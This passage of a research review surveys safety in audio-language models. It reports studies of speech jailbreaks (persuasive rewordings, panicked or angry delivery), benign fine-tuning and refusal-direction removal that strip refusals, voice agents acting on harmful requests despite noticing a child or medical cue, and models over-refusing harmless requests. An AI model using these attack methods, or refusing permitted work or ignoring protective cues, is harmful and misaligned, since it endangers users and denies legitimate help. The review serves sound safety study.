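Results from five models broadly support this. Chen and colleagues report average harm scores of 0.04 in text and 0.05 in speech for plain requests, and 0.82 in text and 0.70 in speech for persuasive rewordings. Rewordings that had worked on Qwen3-Omni averaged 0.71 when the researchers played them as speech to four other models. A flaw in one encoder would be unlikely to explain this result, which suggests that many backbones share weaknesses.

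For plain requests, the share of answers without a refusal phrase rose from 10% in text to 26% in speech, although harm scores hardly changed. Some of these answers were probably vague or off topic. Safety would therefore appear to decline much more if measured by counting refusals than by counting harmful answers.

JALMBench reports more mixed results for text attacks converted to speech. Persuasive rewording, with 40 tries for each request, succeeded for 86.3% of requests in text and 90.4% in speech. From text to speech, the success rates of two attacks built on invented scenarios fell from 36.8% to 21.8% and from 33.2% to 22.8%. The success rate of a fourth attack, which places examples of harmful answers before the request, rose from 15.6% to 42.3%. The spoken versions of these attacks can last several minutes, so the results may depend as much on how well a model understands and remembers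 long audio as on whether it refuses.

Closeness to text is sufficient for refusals to carry over to speech, but they can also carry over without it. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) reports that speech and text are only weakly aligned inside Qwen2-Audio, whose attack success rates for text and speech were almost equal in JALMBench. The paper's experiments on whether similar internal states lead to the same answer suggest that researchers should also examine the late layers, where the answer forms. Similarity on a geometric measure is a weaker property than the small divergence that the theorem requires.

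*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) found that refusal signals taken from text also work on images and video, but that poor alignment makes models refuse safe inputs.

The theorem has two limits that matter for voice assistants. It covers only requests with the same content in speech and text, so it doesn't apply when the voice conveys something the transcript lacks, such as that the person asking about tablets is a child. It also covers only speech from an ordinary speaker or synthesiser. An attacker who computes a change to the waveform may push the backbone into states that neither ordinary speech nor text would produce.

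### Newer models

The models in JALMBench date from 2023 to early 2025. Studies from 2026 suggest that newer models are fairly good at refusing harmful requests that are spoken plainly. *VoxSafeBench* (2026), a benchmark in English and Chinese, found that leading open and closed models refuse harmful requests about as often in speech as in text. But the models often protected secrets such as account numbers less well in speech. Attacks spread over several turns weakened refusals in both speech and text.

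*Safety for Whom?* (2026) tested assistants for wearable devices, which receive video along with the user's question. Every model except Qwen2.5-Omni-7B showed a better understanding of safety when the question was typed than when a synthesiser spoke it. The drop from text to speech was particularly large for VITA-1.5 and Baichuan 1.5 and smaller for closed models. VITA-1.5's refusals had carried over well to speech in JALMBench, but recognising a danger from video and a question together is harder than refusing an openly harmful request.

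Aloufi and colleagues addressed the comprehension problem by scoring safety only when a model had understood the request. On 1,400 spoken requests, they counted 9.9% of Phi-4-Multimodal's answers and 11.4% of Qwen2-Audio's as unsafe, including risky answers that came with a warning. By their measure, safety declined from text to speech by 22% for Phi-4-Multimodal and 31% for Qwen2-Audio. The 31% decline conflicts with the nearly equal rates in JALMBench. The size of the decline is uncertain because the two studies used different requests and different definitions of an unsafe answer, and because the human annotator in a small check agreed with only 68% of the automatic safety labels.

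Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran the widest recent test of open models in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*. They played ten models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones, some of them on sensitive topics. On average, the models gave harmful answers to 7.1% of the harmful requests. The study had no written version of the test, so it shows how safe the models were in speech but not how much of that safety carried over from text.

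| Model | Harmful answers to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 0% | 25% |
| Fun-Audio-Chat | 0% | 14% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 1% | 18% |
| MOSS-Audio 4B | 1% | 56% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2% | 24% |
| Voxtral Mini | 6% | 10% |
| MOSS-Audio 8B | 7% | 12% |
| MiDashengLM | 13% | 5% |
| Voxtral Small | 19% | 1% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 22% | 6% |

Qwen3-Omni and Phi-4-Multimodal refuse spoken requests using continuous features, so models don't need discrete tokens to do this. However, MOSS-Audio 4B, which gave only one harmful answer, also refused more than half of the harmless requests, and the three models with the most harmful answers refused the fewest harmless requests. Much of the variation in the table may therefore reflect how readily each model refuses any request, harmful or not.

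Voxtral Small (24 billion parameters) and Voxtral Mini (3 billion) use the same Whisper-based encoder design, but Small gave harmful answers three times as often. Small also refused only one of the 100 harmless requests, which suggests that its backbone interpreted the speech well and was more likely to answer.

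## Fine-tuning the language model while the encoder stays fixed

Fine-tuning can show where refusals are lost more clearly than comparing finished models does. If developers train only the backbone, it receives the same input for each recording as before, so any refusal that disappears must have been lost in the backbone. Roh and colleagues ran this test in April 2026, training on harmless audio such as a company might use to adapt a voice model to its customers' questions.

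### The set-up

They trained Kimi-Audio, Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni with LoRA, which keeps a layer's original weights W and adds a small trainable correction:

y = Wx + s·BAx

A and B are thin matrices and s is a fixed scale. The main training set, SD-QA, has 6,083 factual questions with short answers, spoken by people from 11 English accent regions. For example, the answer to "When was the polio vaccine developed?" is "1955".

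The test used 520 requests from AdvBench and 939 from a collection that the paper calls SafetyBench. That name is probably a mistake, because *SafetyBench* (2023) consists of 11,435 multiple-choice questions. The 939 requests match *Do-Not-Answer* (2023), including the category counts that *Risk and Response in Large Language Models* (2024) lists. Google's speech synthesiser converted all the requests to audio.

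### Ranking harmless recordings

*What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024) had shown for text models that 100 harmless examples chosen for their similarity to harmful ones weaken safety far more than 100 random ones. A recording can resemble a harmful request in its words, its sound or both. Roh and colleagues turned every recording into a vector and measured its distance to the nearest harmful request:

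d_i = min_j [1 − cos(b_i, h_j)]

Here b_i is the vector for harmless recording i, and h_j is the vector for harmful request j. The language model was then trained on the closest 25%, 50% or 75% of the recordings.

Closeness depends on the network that produces the vectors. They used Sentence-BERT, which takes transcripts as input, to compare words, and WavLM to compare sound, although WavLM's features also carry the words well enough for accurate transcription. Whisper large-v3 gave a mixed ranking, and each model's own encoder gave a fourth.

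When closeness is measured in words, the pairings make sense to a human reader. For example, a question about which organisation the 9/11 attackers belonged to was nearest to a request about infiltrating a government agency. Whisper's pairings look arbitrary, with the polio question nearest to a request for help hacking a corporate network. In either case, a moderator screening the training data would find nothing to remove.

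### How much refusal the models lost

The table gives the share of AdvBench requests that got a harmful answer after training on a quarter of SD-QA.

| Training data | Kimi-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 | Qwen2.5-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.62% | 7.69% | 0.19% |
| Closest in words | 87.12% | 20.19% | 9.42% |
| Closest in sound | 34.62% | below 7.69% | 23.46% |
| Farthest in words | 3.27% | 3.27% | 5.19% |
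| Farthest in sound | 2.12% | 5.96% | 10.77% |

Training on a random quarter of the data raised Qwen2.5-Omni's rate to 5.19%, while training on the quarter closest in its own encoder's space raised it to 30.09%. Kimi-Audio's rate fell to 2.88% after training on a random half. So further training doesn't always weaken refusals, and the choice of recordings can matter a great deal. On a spoken reasoning test, Kimi-Audio lost 5.3 points, Audio Flamingo 3 lost 4.0, and Qwen2.5-Omni gained 0.7, so the models had not simply broken down.

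The 87.12% figure is close to a worst case because the ranking appears to have used the AdvBench requests as its harmful examples, and the model was then tested on AdvBench. On Do-Not-Answer, the same fine-tuning raised the figure from 14.16% to 26.30%, a much smaller increase.

The source of the recordings mattered too. When Roh and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Omni on synthetic accented speech or spoken exam questions, its AdvBench rate stayed below 2% even with the closest samples. Kimi-Audio's rate reached 71.15% after training on the exam questions. Training on answers with written-out reasoning barely changed the AdvBench rates of the two models they tested, perhaps because the reasoning lets a model change course before it answers.

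Harm did not consistently increase with more data. With the recordings farthest in sound, Kimi-Audio's rate was 2.12% after training on a quarter of them, 21.54% after half and 8.18% after three quarters. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) found that harm in text models peaks at 50 to 100 selected samples and then declines, possibly because larger selections dilute the harmful ones. Dilution might explain why a rate falls with more data, but not why it rises and then falls with recordings chosen for being distant.

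Chance is a more likely explanation. For *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), Cao, Lyu and colleagues repeated each text fine-tune with three random seeds. The share of harmful requests that a model complied with differed between seeds by a median of 5 percentage points and by as much as 26. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), one small Llama model scored 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness depending on the seed. Roh and colleagues give a single figure for each condition, so many of their smaller differences could be noise, but Kimi-Audio's rise to 87% is far too large to be explained that way.

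### Training on speech and on its transcript

Roh and colleagues also trained two of the models on transcripts of the recordings closest in wording. They left out Kimi-Audio because its fine-tuning code requires audio.

| Training data, closest quarter | Audio Flamingo 3 | Qwen2.5-Omni |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.69% | 0.19% |
| Audio | 20.19% | 9.42% |
| Transcripts | 2.12% | 16.35% |

Fine-tuning Audio Flamingo 3 on the same questions and answers made it less safe when they were presented as speech and safer when they were presented as text. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Omni on either form weakened its refusals, and text weakened them more.

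Roh and colleagues attribute this to the projectors. They argue that Audio Flamingo 3's projector compresses speech into a region of the backbone's input space far from the written requests the model learned to refuse, so training on speech changes the backbone where its refusals are weakly established. Qwen2.5-Omni places speech close to text, so training on either disturbs the same refusals.

### The refusal direction

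To look for the lost refusals inside the backbone, Roh and colleagues adapted a method from text models. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, recorded a model's internal state after 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted the averages:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

Dividing r by its length gives a unit vector r̂. In tests on 13 chat models, removing this direction from the state x, with x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂, made the models answer harmful requests. Adding r to the state made them refuse harmless ones, such as a question about the benefits of yoga. It is called a refusal direction because of these two results.

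Roh and colleagues used only harmful requests, the 520 from AdvBench, and compared those that the original model refused with those it answered. At each layer ℓ of the backbone, with h as the state at the last input position,

r^(ℓ) = mean of h over refused requests − mean of h over answered requests

p^(ℓ) = h · r̂^(ℓ)

The projection p measures how far a state points towards refusal. Suppose each state has two numbers, and the average state is (4, 3) for refused requests and (1, −1) for answered ones. Dividing the difference, (3, 4), by its length, 5, gives r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). The projection is then 4.8 for a state of (4, 3) and 1.6 for a state of (2, 0.5).

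Roh and colleagues computed the direction once, from the original model, and kept it fixed. In Audio Flamingo 3, the average projection at layer 26 of the backbone was about 186 before training. It fell to 34 after training on the closest quarter of the audio and to 8 after training on three quarters. The model trained on three quarters gave harmful answers to 32.12% of requests. The projection was much higher after training on the transcripts than after training on the audio. In Qwen2.5-Omni, it fell from about 310 to 37 after training on audio.

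The original Qwen2.5-Omni refused 519 requests and answered only one, so its direction r is the average state for the refused requests minus the state for that single answered request. As a result, r also includes anything unusual about that request, such as its topic or length. Audio Flamingo 3 answered 40 requests, which is a better sample but still a small one. Roh and colleagues also don't report removing or adding the direction to check that it controls refusal.

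In the paper's own results, the projection seems to track harmful answers only loosely. Qwen2.5-Omni's projection fell by 88% after training on audio, yet the model gave harmful answers to fewer than one request in ten. After training on transcripts, the projection was slightly higher, at 42, but the model gave harmful answers more often.

Foo and Lee ran the missing kind of check on the same two models, using directions fitted to harmful and harmless spoken requests. They removed the direction at one place at a time and measured how far the model's preference for refusal openings over compliant ones fell. In Qwen2.5-Omni, it fell by 7.10 from a starting value of 6.85 when they removed the direction at layer 16 of the backbone, but by only 0.013 when they removed it at the projector. The largest effect in Audio Flamingo 3 also came from the backbone. In Qwen2.5-Omni, removing a direction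 fitted to typed requests had 99% as much effect on the response to speech as removing one fitted to spoken requests, which is strong evidence that the model refuses speech using mechanisms it learned from text.

The front end still matters. Silencing the encoder's output lowered the same measure by 4.7, and the test could have missed a signal spread over many directions in the projector. The size of the backbone effect also depends on which harmless requests are used for comparison. Foo and Lee generated theirs from templates, and the drop at layer 16 shrank to 1.79 with naturally worded requests. A lower preference for refusing also does not always change the answer. Removing the direction turned three quarters of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers, but none of DeSTA2.5's.

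Treating refusal as a single direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, such as those based on safety or on a model's limitations.

### Recognising harm without refusing it

Roh and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned models still recognise harmful requests but no longer refuse them. They note that the encoder's output is unchanged, but freezing the encoder guarantees this, and it doesn't show what the backbone recognises. Their stronger evidence is that refusals returned when they added a system prompt (text placed before the user's request) with an instruction to refuse harmful requests. This suggests that the models can still tell which requests are harmful, unless they started refusing everything.

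Cao and colleagues measured recognition of harmful requests directly in text models. They trained a linear classifier (a probe) on an original chat model's internal states to separate harmful from harmless requests, then applied it unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions of eight models. At the last token of the request, the probe separated them almost perfectly in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

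The change appeared at the last position before the answer, where the gap between harmful and harmless requests shrank to a median of 38% of its original size in models whose refusals had weakened, and 87% in the others. The requests a model went on to answer had moved furthest towards the harmless side. A probe can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it, and this probe was less accurate on requests from unfamiliar collections. Even on those requests, the models with weakened refusals kept a median of 84% of the gap at the end of the request.

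These results support Roh and colleagues' conclusion but contradict their explanation. Roh and colleagues say that fine-tuning overwrites both recognition and refusal in text models, unlike in speech models. But Cao and colleagues found that recognition survived in all 138 text models, none of which had an audio encoder to freeze. The split between recognition and refusal therefore seems to be a general property of fine-tuned backbones.

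Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, reached a similar view with a different method. They took a version of Llama 3.1 that had been given extra safety training and fine-tuned it on 100 harmless examples, after which it gave unsafe answers to 59.6% of harmful requests. Starting each answer with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut that to 2.1% without retraining. In a version with less safety training, the same change cut the rate only from 85.7% to 34.9%. A probe like that of Cao and colleagues would directly test how fine-tuned speech models recognize spoken requests, but nobody seems to have applied one.

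### Does the front end decide which similarity matters?

Roh and colleagues also claim that the front end's design determines which harmless recordings weaken safety when used for fine-tuning. In their account, how closely the words resemble those of harmful recordings matters most for Kimi-Audio, because its tokens preserve content and drop details of the voice. Similarity in sound does no harm in Audio Flamingo 3, whose projector discards acoustic features, but it matters in Qwen2.5-Omni, which passes Whisper's output through intact.

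The ordering within each model somewhat supports this. Closeness in words did more damage than closeness in sound in Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3, and less in Qwen2.5-Omni. But the differences are about 17 points in Audio Flamingo 3 and 14 in Qwen2.5-Omni, within the range that Cao and colleagues saw between seeds.

The explanations also fit the models poorly. Kimi-Audio has a continuous branch that carries the voice past its quantizer. When Roh and colleagues added café noise to its training recordings, the rate of harmful answers was 0.96%, compared with 87.12% without it, although the words were the same. With traffic noise, the rate was 18.46%. Closeness in words alone can't explain the harmful answers if café noise removes the effect.

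For Audio Flamingo 3, they name the mixed Whisper ranking as the most damaging and report a rate of 24.42% after training on half the data. Yet training on three quarters of the data, ranked by words, produced a higher rate of 32.12%. Qwen2.5-Omni uses a modified Whisper encoder, which started from Whisper large-v3 and was then trained further, according to the *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025).

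Training settings also differed. Kimi-Audio was trained for five passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.0002, Audio Flamingo 3 for three passes at 0.00002, and Qwen2.5-Omni at a rate of 0.0001. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* found that harm in text models rises to a plateau at learning rates above 0.00005, and only Audio Flamingo 3 was below that level. The difference in learning rates may explain much of the difference between models, but not why the more damaging ranking varies from model to model.

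The meaning of "close in sound" is also uncertain, because one synthesiser produced every harmful request. Those requests form a tight cluster in WavLM's embedding space, apart from the natural speech in SD-QA, so the ranking may partly select recordings that resemble the synthetic voice. Whisper's encoder placed some harmless synthetic questions at a distance of zero from harmful requests.

All three encoders descend from Whisper, so the study compares what happens after the encoder rather than different kinds of encoder. Roh and colleagues say no widely adopted alternative exists among competitive models with safety training. Qwen3-Omni would be a candidate because its encoder is newly trained, although *Whisper-AuT* describes that encoder as Whisper-like. A stronger test would attach different projectors to the same backbone, train them with identical settings and repeat every run with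 several seeds.

### Two remedies and their exceptions

If recordings close to harmful requests cause the damage, a developer could train on the most distant ones. This worked for Audio Flamingo 3, whose rates fell below their starting values on both test sets, regardless of the amount of data or whether distance was measured by words or sound. Kimi-Audio also became safer on AdvBench when trained on recordings distant in words, but training on half the data raised its rate on Do-Not-Answer from 14.16% to 23.32%. Training it on recordings distant in sound gave the erratic results described above.

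The method failed for Qwen2.5-Omni. Its AdvBench rate rose under every selection, and the quarter most distant in words raised it exactly as much as a random quarter. On Do-Not-Answer, its rate rose from 3.41% to between 17% and 21% in four of the six conditions. The paper's figures for the other two, 6.54% and 1.73%, are probably copying errors, since they repeat the AdvBench figures and neither is a possible share of 939 requests. Roh and colleagues suggest that a model that starts with almost no harmful answers is fragile to any further training. Guo and colleagues similarly found that, in text models, training on the 100 examples least in conflict with safety still raised the rate of unsafe answers above 52%.

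The system prompt worked better. The idea comes from *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024), which recommended fine-tuning text models without a safety prompt and adding one only at test time.

| Model | AdvBench, without prompt | AdvBench, with prompt | Do-Not-Answer, without prompt | Do-Not-Answer, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 65.58% | 0.00% | 17.78% | 0.43% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 24.42% | 0.00% | 21.41% | 5.86% |
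| Qwen2.5-Omni | 30.09% | 0.58% | 24.92% | 5.92% |

Qwen2.5-Omni did not quite return to its original rates of 0.19% and 3.41%. Roh and colleagues describe these as the most vulnerable versions of each model, but these do not include the Kimi-Audio version with a rate of 87.12% or the Audio Flamingo 3 version with a rate of 32.12%. They also give no figures for harmless requests under the prompt, which tells the model to refuse anything "illegal, harmful, unethical, or dangerous". A model that applied this instruction too broadly might refuse to tell the child how many tablets are safe.

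## Safety that depends on the voice or the background sound

A front end that passes on only the words gives the backbone the same input whether a child or an adult asks how many tablets to take, although the right answers differ. Suppose the backbone then gives the cautious answer that suits a child with probability p, and the adult's answer otherwise. If children and adults call equally often, the share of right answers is

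½p + ½(1 − p) = ½

for every value of p. Training can change p, but it can't raise the share above one half. The backbone can only ask for the caller's age or give an answer that covers both cases.

Models that do receive the voice often do no better. In *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) played models 200 questions whose answers depend on the speaker's age, each in a child's voice and an adult's. Qwen2.5-Omni gave an answer that suited the speaker 50.5% of the time and Kimi-Audio 49.8%, almost the same as if they had read only a transcript.

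### Telling three failures apart

A child's voice might not change the model's answer for three reasons. The front end may not encode the cue, the backbone may lose it before producing the answer, or the backbone may detect it but still answer as if it were absent. Only the first problem requires a new front end.

Layer-wise probes can show how far a cue travels through a model. Researchers freeze the model and train a small classifier at each layer to tell children from adults. High accuracy in the backbone's first layers shows that the front end passed the cue on, and a drop in later layers suggests that the backbone lost it. As with tokens, low accuracy is weaker evidence than high accuracy, because a simple classifier can miss information that is present.

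A perception probe tests whether the model can identify a cue when asked directly, for example whether the voice belongs to a child or an adult. A correct answer shows that the backbone can use the cue for at least one purpose, but if the model gets it wrong, the probe doesn't show where the cue was lost.

Researchers can also write the cue into the request, as in "The speaker is a child". If the model still gives an unsuitable answer, it hasn't learned how to adjust its answer to the cue, and detecting the cue more accurately in the audio wouldn't help.

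### Cues that models identify and ignore

*VoxSafeBench* applies perception probes to eight versions of leading models. For two of them, Gemini 3 Pro and the reasoning version of Qwen3-Omni, it also compares answers when a cue is heard with answers when the same cue is written. In one test, a speaker asks how to use a power drill. The model should give an adult instructions but tell a child that this is a job to do with an adult. Other tests use slurred speech, an angry voice, or a child audible behind an adult speaker. The researchers checked that every transcript was harmless by itself. Before each request, they also reminded the models that the speaker and surroundings might matter, without naming the cue.

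The main measure is the safety awareness rate, the share of answers that mention the cue and then either warn the user or decline. The table compares it with the share of recordings in which the model identified the cue when asked.

| Model | Child's voice, identified | Child's voice, acted on | Slurred speech, identified | Slurred speech, acted on | Child in background, identified | Child in background, acted on |
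|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 1.3% | 0.3% | 72.4% | 1.4% | 43.0% | 1.5% |
| MiMo-Audio | 1.0% | 4.0% | 6.1% | 11.3% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 90.0% | 0.5% | 61.2% | 12.6% | 91.5% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-Omni, reasoning version | 92.0% | 18.5% | 81.6% | 25.9% | 96.0% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o Audio | 57.5% | 0.0% | 92.8% | 2.7% | 39.1% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.4% | 49.3% | 90.0% | 40.3% | 64.0% | 32.8% |
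| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.1% | 39.5% | 92.5% | 76.1% | 84.5% | 42.5% |

Qwen3-Omni identified the speaker as a child in 90% of recordings, yet it answered 98.2% of the children's requests directly, with no sign that it had taken the speaker's age into account. Its front end must have passed on enough information to recognise a child, so the failure is in the backbone.

A low awareness rate doesn't always mean dangerous answers, because a safe answer that never mentions the child earns no credit. Kimi-Audio also answered only a third of the children's requests directly, and most of its other answers were broken, off topic or generic.

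Kimi-Audio and MiMo-Audio had perception scores of around 1%. Guessing between "child" and "adult" would give about 50%, so they must have called nearly every child an adult. The scores appear to come only from recordings that contain the cue. If so, a model that called every speaker a child would score 100%, and Qwen3-Omni's 90% doesn't by itself show that it can tell children from adults.

Written cues help to separate ignoring a cue from not knowing how to respond. Let A be a model's awareness rate when it hears the cue, T its rate when it reads the cue, and R the best rate among three text models that read it. Then

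R − A = (T − A) + (R − T)

For the child's voice, Gemini 3 Pro has a shortfall of 53.0 points. Of these, 45.5 occur only when the model has to tell from the audio that the speaker is a child, and 7.5 remain even when the text says so. For an angry speaker asking about a dangerous tool, the shortfall is 72.5 points, and 56.8 of them remain even when the text states that the speaker is agitated. The other 15.7 occur only when the model has to tell this from the audio.

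Most of the recordings are synthetic. When three adults recorded some of the same scripts, average awareness rates changed by at most 3.2 points. That check covered emotion and background sounds but not children's voices, so results for real children may differ.

### What voice agents do on the phone

*Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) tests the actions voice agents take, because an agent may cause harm even if its spoken reply sounds careful. Its benchmark, VoxParity, has 183 phone scenarios from 14 sectors. In each, the words stay fixed while the sound changes, and the correct action usually changes with it. If a caller placing a bet sounds like a child, the agent should suspend the bet and check the caller's age. If a medical monitor beeps in the background while a customer agrees to have their power disconnected, the agent should put the disconnection on hold. A program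 compares the agent's chosen action with the correct one, so the score doesn't depend on another model's judgement.

An agent could also act differently on audio because it misheard a word. To allow for this, VoxParity compares each system with a cascade that uses Whisper's transcripts:

gain = (A − T) − (A_c − T_c)

A is the system's score on the audio, T is its score on the exact transcript, and A_c and T_c are the cascade's corresponding scores. Of the 23 systems that accept both audio and text, 11 had a gain reliably above zero. On calls with an audible cue, the median score across all 28 systems was 0.34 out of 1, the same as the cascade's.

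When the sound called for protection, the 28 systems carried out the routine request 41% of the time, compared with 58% for the cascade. They overreacted on 12% of ordinary calls. So hearing the caller helps, but most of the errors still come from following the words and not the sound. Across the 27 systems with readable perception probes, the agents acted on only 40% of the protective cues they had identified, whether or not a life was at risk.

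Mangla estimates that perfect audio perception would add 0.04 to the scores of the four leading systems, while perfect decisions would add 0.28. All four identified the medical monitor, but three scheduled the disconnection anyway. But perception still fails in some cases. None of the four detected that a caller asking for an inhaler refill was gasping for breath, and all four processed the refill.

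The leading systems did much better when the scenario stated the relevant rule. On calls where the cue was the caller's emotional state, their gain was 0.33 with a stated rule and zero without one. They followed the words in 6% of cases after identifying panic, gasping or grief, but in 52% after identifying quieter states such as confusion, resignation or slurring.

Only the pass-or-fail test was confirmatory, and Mangla chose the other analyses after looking at the data. Nearly all the scored recordings use one synthetic voice. People rated only some of the clips, and an AI judge approved the rest, although it had agreed with people on only a third of 61 clips. Some systems may therefore have missed emotions because the recordings conveyed them poorly.

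### Where the voice fades inside the backbone

Kimi-Audio calls every child an adult in perception probes, but this result doesn't show where in the model the age cue is lost. Yang and colleagues trained layer-wise probes for age, gender and emotion on Kimi-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni, which both have 28-layer backbones. The probes were accurate in layers 0 to 6, but accuracy fell from layer 7 onward until it was close to chance. So Kimi-Audio's front end passes on the speaker's age, and the failure that *VoxSafeBench* attributes to perception happens in the backbone.

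Another probe, for the speaker's intent, showed the opposite pattern. It did poorly in layers 0 to 6, improved sharply at layer 7 and declined after layer 14. The backbone seems to extract the meaning of a request in the same layers where the voice becomes harder to detect.

The researchers then had one synthetic voice say "I'm six years old" or "I'm thirty years old" before each question. The backbone's internal states for the two ages moved apart from layer 7 onwards. When a real difference in voice conveyed the age instead, the states for the child and the adult grew more alike through layers 7 to 14.

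The later layers probably still hold some of the information. When Yang and colleagues trained only layers 20 to 27 of Qwen2.5-Omni, its score for suiting answers to the speaker's age rose from 0.01 to 0.575 on a scale from −1 to 1. Those layers receive only what earlier layers pass on, so the age information must have reached them in a form the probe could not read well. The same training did not raise Kimi-Audio's score.

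*Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) traced speaking style through four models and also located the loss after the front end. Probes late in the encoder identified the style with 82 to 85% accuracy, and the projector rearranged the information without blocking it. Qwen2-Audio's backbone then preserved the style, while two other backbones weakened it or lost most of it.

### Training the backbone to act on the voice

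If the cue reaches the backbone, training the backbone alone should help. Yang and colleagues tested this with 70 questions in children's voices on topics such as electricity, fire and medicine, including one about how many sleeping pills to take. Before training, Qwen2.5-Omni responded suitably to 5 of them and Kimi-Audio to 3. After training, they responded suitably to 68 and 69, respectively.

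The training data contained 9,000 recordings, with each of 4,500 questions spoken in two contrasting voices and paired with a different answer for each voice. It included none of the 70 test questions. The researchers kept the encoder frozen and trained a small set of added weights in the backbone's first 15 layers. In the larger test with both children and adults, only about 3% of answers treated the speaker as the wrong age group, so the models had not simply become cautious with everyone.

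The result may not carry over fully to real children, because the test and the training data appear to use the same 11 synthetic child voices. In a separate test on the speaker's gender, switching to other synthetic voices cut Kimi-Audio's rate of suitable answers from 96.5% to 75.0% with one synthesiser and to 68.5% with another. Qwen2.5-Omni stayed at 90% or above.

Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *ParaBridge*, needed no written target answers. They started from the observation that a reminder to pay attention to the voice makes a model more careful. During training, the model answers a recording without the reminder. At each step of that answer, the method compares the model's probabilities for the next token without the reminder, p, and with it, q:

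JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = ½(p + q)

This quantity, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. Training reduces it by moving p towards q, so the model learns to behave as if the reminder were there even when it isn't. The table shows safety awareness rates on *VoxSafeBench* for the reasoning version of Qwen3-Omni.

| Cue | Original model | Original model with reminder | After training, no reminder |
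|---|---|---|---|
| Child's voice | 6.1% | 17.1% | 18.4% |
| Child in background | 0.0% | 45.8% | 58.6% |
| Emotion | 0.0% | 29.4% | 55.6% |
| Impaired speaker | 8.0% | 13.2% | 14.9% |
| Average of all six tasks | 14.6% | 29.0% | 40.3% |

Training used 1,000 recordings and took under three hours, and scores on three general benchmarks changed by less than 0.4 points. But for a child's voice, the trained model did only about as well as it had with the reminder before training. The model learns from the answers it gives when reminded, so training adds little where the reminder barely works. Yang and colleagues supplied the right answers directly, which may explain their much larger gains, though they used different models and questions.

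The emotion result is doubtful. *VoxSafeBench* reports 1.3% for the same model with a reminder, not 29.4%. The paper gives its percentages to two decimals, and at that precision neither 29.4% nor 55.6% matches a whole number of the emotion test's 160 items. The percentages probably exclude answers that the judge could not classify. If so, they may be based on few answers.

Wang and colleagues also tested harmless counterparts, such as the same request in an adult's voice. The trained model raised a false alarm on 3.4% of them, compared with 6.1% for the original model with the reminder, so it wasn't just refusing certain topics. In three-turn conversations, awareness in the last turn averaged only 7.9%, up from 4.1% for the original model with the reminder. A child who mentions the tablets late in a conversation would get little protection.

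The training could change all 48 layers of the backbone, but the internal states changed noticeably only in the last two. This is consistent with a model that already detects the cue and only has to learn to use it. In Kimi-Audio, where the cue fades much earlier, training the late layers alone had no effect. Which layers are best to train may therefore depend on how deep into the backbone the cue persists.

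### When delivery weakens a refusal

The voice can also have too much influence on a model, which should refuse a harmful request whether the speaker sounds calm or frightened. In *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs*, Qian and Li (2026) synthesised 95 harmful requests in several styles without changing the words. In four styles that used the same synthetic speaker, Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers to 4 requests when the voice was neutral, 38 when it was panicked, 35 when it was angry and 32 when it was fast.

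The effect on GPT-4o was smaller. It gave a harmful answer to 15 of the 95 requests (16%) in at least one of six styles, compared with about 2% in the neutral style. Part of this difference arises because six tries give the model more chances to produce a harmful answer than one. The same problem probably affects the paper's comparison of delivery with wording. Emotional delivery produced 44 harmful answers and emotional wording in a flat voice produced 11, but 44 is also the total for all six styles.

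The styles change pitch, loudness and speed at once, so the results can't show which one matters. Qian and Li removed recordings that a speech recogniser transcribed badly, though smaller recognition differences may remain. They suggest that emotional speech may be rare in safety training, or that the model treats a distressed voice as a sign of crisis and tries to help. Requests about self-harm had the highest success rate, 10 of 15. This fits the second explanation, but the sample is small.

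An earlier study, *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025), found very different results for the same model. It tested harmful requests spoken in several emotions and at three levels of intensity. Qwen2-Audio gave the most unsafe answers to sad speech, but the rate was only 2.3% at low intensity, 3.5% at medium and 2.5% at high. These percentages fit a set of 520 requests, so the highest and lowest rates differ by about six answers. For Typhoon-audio, the rate for angry speech was between 70% and 74%, which shows the model's weak safety more than an effect of intensity.

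Qian and Li's 40% rate for panic is more than ten times the highest of these rates for Qwen2-Audio. The studies used different requests and may differ in their synthesisers and scoring, and nobody has tested both sets of recordings under one procedure. Delivery can weaken refusals, but the size of the effect on a typical request is uncertain, even for Qwen2-Audio alone.

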